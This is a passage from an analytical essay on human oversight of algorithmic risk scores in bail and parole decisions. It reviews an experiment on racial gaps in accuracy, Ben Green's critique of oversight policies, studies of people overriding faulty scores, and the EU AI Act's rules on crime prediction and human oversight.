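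If a participant has no racial bias and is right 60% of the time, the average gap from chance alone is roughly

$$0.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of decisions about each racial group. The table compares this with the gaps in the experiment.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy | Average racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
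| No AI | 8 | 60.2% | 26.6 points | 28 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 59.4% | 16.7 points | 20 points |
| Recommendation and chart | 32 | 59.8% | 11.1 points | 14 points |

The gaps shrank about as much as they would have if nobody had been biased in any condition. This calculation suggests that the unequal numbers mattered, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation beforehand that they would not. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the chart reduced bias.

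The chart did not improve overall accuracy either, and could hardly have done so, because the researchers had balanced the AI's recommendations to be right only half the time and generated the charts with random numbers. The share of people denied parole who went on to reoffend did rise, from an average of 45% per participant without AI to 63% with the chart. But half the candidates reoffended and participants made about 60% of their decisions correctly, so at least 55% of all the denials without AI must have been right. The 45% average is probably low because some participants denied parole to very few people.

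Participants also found the system harder to use with the chart, and they agreed with the AI about as often as before (57%, compared with 59%). A busy judge might ignore such a chart.

Changing when officials see the score might be easier than explaining it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people made legal judgements with AI support. People judged the evidence better when the AI was wrong if they recorded their own view before seeing the AI's. When the AI was right, seeing its view first seemed to help in the first experiment, but the benefit was not significant in the larger second one. A court could therefore ask Reed's judge to write down her own estimate before she sees the score, though nobody seems to have tested this with real bail decisions.

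### Does human oversight protect people or the tool?

If officials cannot reliably recognise bad advice, a rule that leaves them in charge might do harm by making a poor tool more acceptable. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), based on a survey of 41 policies. He argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies still reassure the public, so agencies can adopt tools they could not otherwise justify. When something goes wrong, the agency or the company that sold the tool can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

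The Wisconsin court's decision to allow COMPAS, despite its secret method, fits this argument. The court relied on judges to treat the scores with caution, but a judge who cannot see how COMPAS weighs its inputs has limited ability to tell when caution is needed.

Green wants an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and to provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. He wants the public to then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts the tool. Under this approach, Dane County's trial would come before general use, and a null result would be a reason to reconsider the tool. Green does not conclude that governments should make algorithms binding.

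People do sometimes catch wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers who screen calls about possible child abuse. A technical fault had made the system show some incorrect risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They could also draw on what the caller said and on other records.

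This result is encouraging, but it concerns errors in calculating a score. Reed's judge might similarly notice that a clerk has counted a dismissed charge as a conviction. The judge would find it much harder to notice that a correctly calculated 35% should have been 25%, because no single case can reveal that mistake. Human review may therefore be good at catching faulty records but poor at correcting a badly designed tool.

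The field evidence also suggests that Green's first claim is too strong if he means that human judgement never helps. Dane County's judge imposed less unnecessary bail than the tool would have, and 10% of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study outperformed the algorithm. Green's demand for evidence still holds, because an agency cannot know whether its own officials improve on the algorithm unless it checks.

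### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some crime predictions and requires human oversight of others. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone) or on personality traits. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

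Tools that law enforcement authorities use to predict reoffending on a broader basis are legal, but the Act classes them as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Those people must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027.

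Article 14 lets officials override risk scores, which Louisiana's parole board can no longer do, but it may focus too much on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on such scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence of this tendency among judges. The more common problem in their review is that judges often override scores, with no clear evidence that this improves their decisions. Training staff to resist automation bias could make this problem worse unless the agency also measures how their overrides turn out.
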